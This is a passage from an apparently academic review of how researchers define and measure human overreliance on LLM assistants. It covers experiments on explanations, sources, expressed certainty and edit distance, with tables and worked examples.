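*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a second study led by Kim, controlled more of what participants could do. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of the 48 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong response in nine of those. Participants often looked for sources and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

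The researchers then tested these features on 308 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw one response per question from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right. Each response included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers asked participants not to search for the answers themselves.

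| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right decisions overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

The last row follows from the first two, since Theta was right half the time. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten, so they seem to have helped people tell the two apart.

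Without explanations or sources, participants agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly without help. Participants who ignored Theta would therefore probably have given the wrong answer more than half the time. Under the wrong-output definition, overreliance on these bare answers was 78%, but Theta may have raised the share of wrong answers by less than 28 points. RAIR and RSR would exclude errors that participants and Theta shared, but nobody can calculate either measure from this experiment because the pilot answers came from different people.

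The data are less informative about overreliance under the expected-correctness definition. The researchers told participants that Theta used technology similar to ChatGPT's and was connected to the internet, but not that it would be wrong half the time. A participant who expected it to be right on most factual questions had some reason to accept its answers. To judge whether she relied on it too much, the researchers would have needed to ask how accurate she expected it to be.

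Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted the answer and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in the responses to three particular questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

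A contradiction is a useful test of process because a reader can notice it without opening another page. Readers who accepted the claim about Brazil had the evidence against it in front of them, so their acceptance is hard to defend under the unwarranted-acceptance definition, even if they opened all the sources.

### Clicks compared with outcomes

Each participant received sources with four of Theta's answers. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 opened at least one on all four occasions. Kim and colleagues also report how often participants gave the right answer with and without clicking, from which one can work out the approximate number of cases of each kind:

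| | Opened a source | Opened no source |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 97 | 350 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 57 | 112 |
| Accepted a right answer | 134 | 338 |
| Rejected a right answer | 30 | 114 |

Under the wrong-output definition, the 447 cases in the first row are overreliance. If a researcher instead counts an acceptance as unwarranted whenever the participant opened no source, overreliance covers 688 cases, made up of the 350 wrong answers and 338 right ones that participants accepted without a click. The 350 are overreliance under both definitions, but the other 97 wrong answers and the 338 right ones are overreliance under only one. Those cases make up 35% of the table.

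The 338 resemble the tenant who sent a correct letter without opening her lease. The sources in this experiment tended to be accurate, so many of the 97 participants probably opened a page that could have corrected them and either missed the relevant passage or didn't believe it. The accountant also checked a source, but that register contained the same mistake as the generated figure.

When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question. These figures don't show how much clicking would help everyone, since participants chose when to click and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

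### More right decisions without better judgement

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how inferring process from outcomes can go wrong. Each of the 240 participants judged whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers counted reliance as appropriate whenever the final decision was right. By this measure, written explanations raised appropriate reliance by about three percentage points, a statistically significant gain.

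With explanations, participants followed the AI's right advice in 74.6% of cases, compared with 69.9% without them. They rejected its wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so overreliance did not fall under the wrong-output definition. The researchers warn against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

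Participants would have made the right decision 75% of the time if they had accepted every AI recommendation, but the four groups did so only 62% to 67% of the time. This suggests that they followed the AI too rarely or rejected it in the wrong cases. The researchers did not collect participants' own first judgements, so they could not calculate the reliance and discrimination losses that Guo and colleagues use to separate these two faults.

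Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, showing them made participants reject wrong advice less often (25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%). The researchers had selected the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. The researchers did not record whether participants looked at the separate assessments, so they couldn't tell whether participants had noticed the disagreement and ignored it. Time spent on each car would have been a poor measure of this, because the website required at least 20 seconds per car.

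In fact-checking, researchers can study a verdict, an explanation and the evidence behind them separately. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes a user study on how evidence and explanations help people validate a model's verdict on a claim. Sun also notes that an explanation may be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

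The difference between reading an assistant's explanation and checking its evidence matters for any definition of overreliance that considers process. Suppose that an assistant tells a journalist that a minister's quotation is genuine, explains why and links to a transcript of the speech. She can learn the assistant's argument from the explanation, but she has to open the transcript to see whether the words are there. If a log recorded both actions as "viewed supporting material", a researcher could not tell which she had done. To apply the unwarranted-acceptance definition, the researcher would need to record her use of the advice, the explanation and the evidence separately.

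### A risk score for models

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, developed a score that applies to a model instead of a user. It combines how often people rely on answers that sound certain with how often such answers are wrong:

$$\text{Overreliance risk} = P(\text{user relies} \mid \text{sounds certain}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{sounds certain})$$

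To estimate the first rate, they recruited 45 people bilingual in English and another language, for each of three languages. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The wording can greatly affect this choice. In an earlier study in English, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), nobody relied on replies that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 52% relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's".

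Rathi and colleagues estimated the second rate by having models answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects and express how certain they were. In English, people relied on 66.34% of replies that sounded certain. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was wrong in 11.26% of the answers it gave with strong certainty. Multiplying the two rates gives a risk of 7.47%. This figure shows how the score is calculated but doesn't describe current assistants.

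If GPT-4o's confident answers had been wrong half as often, its risk score would have fallen to about 3.7% without any change in how people behaved. The usual wrong-output rate would have stayed at 66%, because participants never saw the answers and so couldn't treat right and wrong ones differently. A company can use the risk score to compare how often two models are likely to mislead people by sounding certain, but not to identify which users relied too much.

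The product is a true probability only if people rely on confident wrong answers as often as on confident right ones. In ordinary use, people see the whole answer and may recognise that it is absurd. The two rates also come from different questions. Someone who accepts a confident answer about the capital of Kiribati might be more careful with one about criminal law.

The score also leaves out how often a model sounds certain. GPT-4o did so in 42% of its English answers, so a risk of 7.47% for those answers corresponds to about 3.1% of all its answers. A model that sounded certain twice as often could have the same score and mislead twice as many people. Hedged wrong answers don't count towards the score either, even if people accept them. This omission matters especially in Japanese, where the model hedged more than in English and participants relied more on its hedged answers.

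The experiment does record one part of process well, since participants had to choose between relying on the AI and looking up the answer. A researcher could apply the unwarranted-acceptance definition to those choices if she also knew how much checking each question needed. But participants chose without seeing an answer, and someone who would accept "I'm sure it's" might reconsider after seeing the answer itself.

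### An answer that is partly right and partly used

All these experiments treat each answer as entirely right or wrong. For longer outputs, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording which components a user accepts and how far the final text differs from the draft. Suppose that a teacher asks an assistant for a short notice about a school trip. It writes:

"The museum opens at nine. Entry is free for pupils. Bags must stay in the cloakroom. The café sells lunch."

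Pupils actually have to pay three euros, but the other statements are correct. The teacher checks the opening time on the museum's website, deletes the sentence about lunch because pupils will bring their own, and sends the rest.

| Statement | Correct | Used | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at nine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free for pupils | No | Yes | No |
| Bags in the cloakroom | Yes | Yes | No |
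| Café sells lunch | Yes | No | No |

She used three of the four statements, so her rate of component acceptance is 75%. Under the wrong-output definition, she over-relied on the statement about entry. Under the unwarranted-acceptance definition, she also over-relied on the statement about bags if she should have checked every statement. Under the missed-goal definition, her use of the whole notice would be overreliance if pupils had to turn back because they had no money.

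A researcher must first decide how to divide the text. If she had treated the notice as one unit, she would have recorded an incorrect notice that the teacher accepted only in part. Counting individual statements instead would treat every error alike, even though a mistake about the cloakroom might cause a minute's delay and a mistake about the price could keep pupils out.

Edit distance avoids the need to divide a text into statements. Counted in words, it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a scale from zero, where the texts are identical, to one:

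$$\text{Normalised edit distance} = \frac{\text{smallest number of edits}}{\text{number of words in the longer text}}$$

The assistant's notice has 20 words and the teacher deleted four, so the distance is 4/20, or 0.20. If a colleague keeps the sentence about lunch but changes "is free" to "costs €3", she replaces two words and her distance is 0.10. By this measure, the colleague relied more on the assistant than the teacher did, although she corrected the only mistake. Edit distance records how much of the wording a person kept, so it measures reliance without showing whether the reliance was appropriate.

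It can also miss ideas that someone keeps but rewords. If the teacher had written "Pupils get in free", she would have changed most of the sentence but repeated the error. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest comparing the meanings of texts, sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph. This could show that the false claim had survived, but it might also rate "Entry is free" and "Entry is not free" as very similar because they share a topic and most of their words.

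Personal advice may have two components, a recommendation and the reasons for it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, presented 121 people with everyday dilemmas and replies from three AI advisers. In 40% of their choices about whom to ask for advice, participants preferred an adviser that argued from the values they ranked higher but recommended the option those values did not favour. Choosing an adviser isn't the same as relying on one, and the dilemmas had no right answers. But if people can accept an adviser's reasons while disagreeing with its recommendation, a researcher who logs only whether they followed the recommendation will miss some of the adviser's influence.

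### Influence over a conversation

For longer conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues propose scoring the assistant's influence at each turn and tracking how much users adopt over the whole session. They want to know, for example, whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. They do not give a formula, and it would be hard to write one that covered every kind of influence.

Suppose a man asks for help with a wedding speech and mentions that he and the groom once went fishing. The assistant suggests building the speech around the trip. He rejects its next four drafts and writes his own speech, all about the trip. A researcher who counted the words he copied at each turn would find almost no influence from the assistant, but its influence would seem large if she followed the theme of the speech through the conversation. He might have chosen the fishing trip without the assistant, though,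 since he mentioned it first.

An experimenter could test this by randomly varying the assistant's first suggestion. If many more speeches were about fishing when the assistant proposed it, the suggestion had influenced people on average. The experimenter still could not be sure whether it had influenced any particular speech.

Even a perfect measure of influence would not show that the man over-relied. His guests may have loved the speech, in which case his reliance would be appropriate under the missed-goal definition. Under the unwarranted-acceptance definition, a researcher would want to know whether he thought about other themes or adopted the first one offered. The conversation log might show that he asked for alternatives, but not what he considered outside the conversation.

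### What a record of checking can prove

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking source clicks and follow-up questions as signs of whether users verify answers. These records help, but a click doesn't prove that someone checked the answer. A person may open a page by accident, read the wrong paragraph, or look only at the website's name. Participants opened a source for one of Theta's wrong answers 154 times, and they accepted the answer anyway in 97 of those cases.

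People who don't open a source may also have good grounds for their judgment. Participants rejected 112 of Theta's wrong answers without opening a source. Some were probably guessing, but others may have known the answer or noticed a contradiction. A nurse who knows that the lungs contain a higher percentage of water than the skin has little reason to look it up when Theta says the opposite. Kim and colleagues chose difficult questions so that few participants would know the answers, so not opening a source is more informative in their experiment than in everyday use.

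Participants can also use a source as evidence without opening it. Several told the researchers that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had given a different answer from Theta's because it provided no links. The researchers had randomly chosen which answers would have links, so the absence of links was unrelated to whether an answer was right. The log looks the same for someone who was reassured by seeing links and someone who never noticed them, even though the first had a reason, however poor, for accepting the answer.

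Follow-up questions are hard to interpret too. In the think-aloud study, participants attempted the same questions again using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 attempts. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight. Some said they felt surer because they had checked sources, others because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. A count of follow-up questions would not distinguish between these reasons, although a repeated answer is much weaker evidence than a good source.

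Researchers must also decide how freely participants may check the assistant's answers. In the medical study, people could use any website, as they would at home, but the researchers had to depend on participants' accounts of what they used elsewhere. In the experiment with Theta, the researchers asked people not to search, so the click log should contain nearly all their outside checks. But when Theta gave no sources, participants could not look anything up, so it would be unfair to blame them for not checking.

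Asking participants why they accepted each answer could fill some of these gaps. It would help distinguish participants who already knew the answer from those who accepted it because its links looked convincing. But participants who expect the question may start checking answers so that they have a reason to give.
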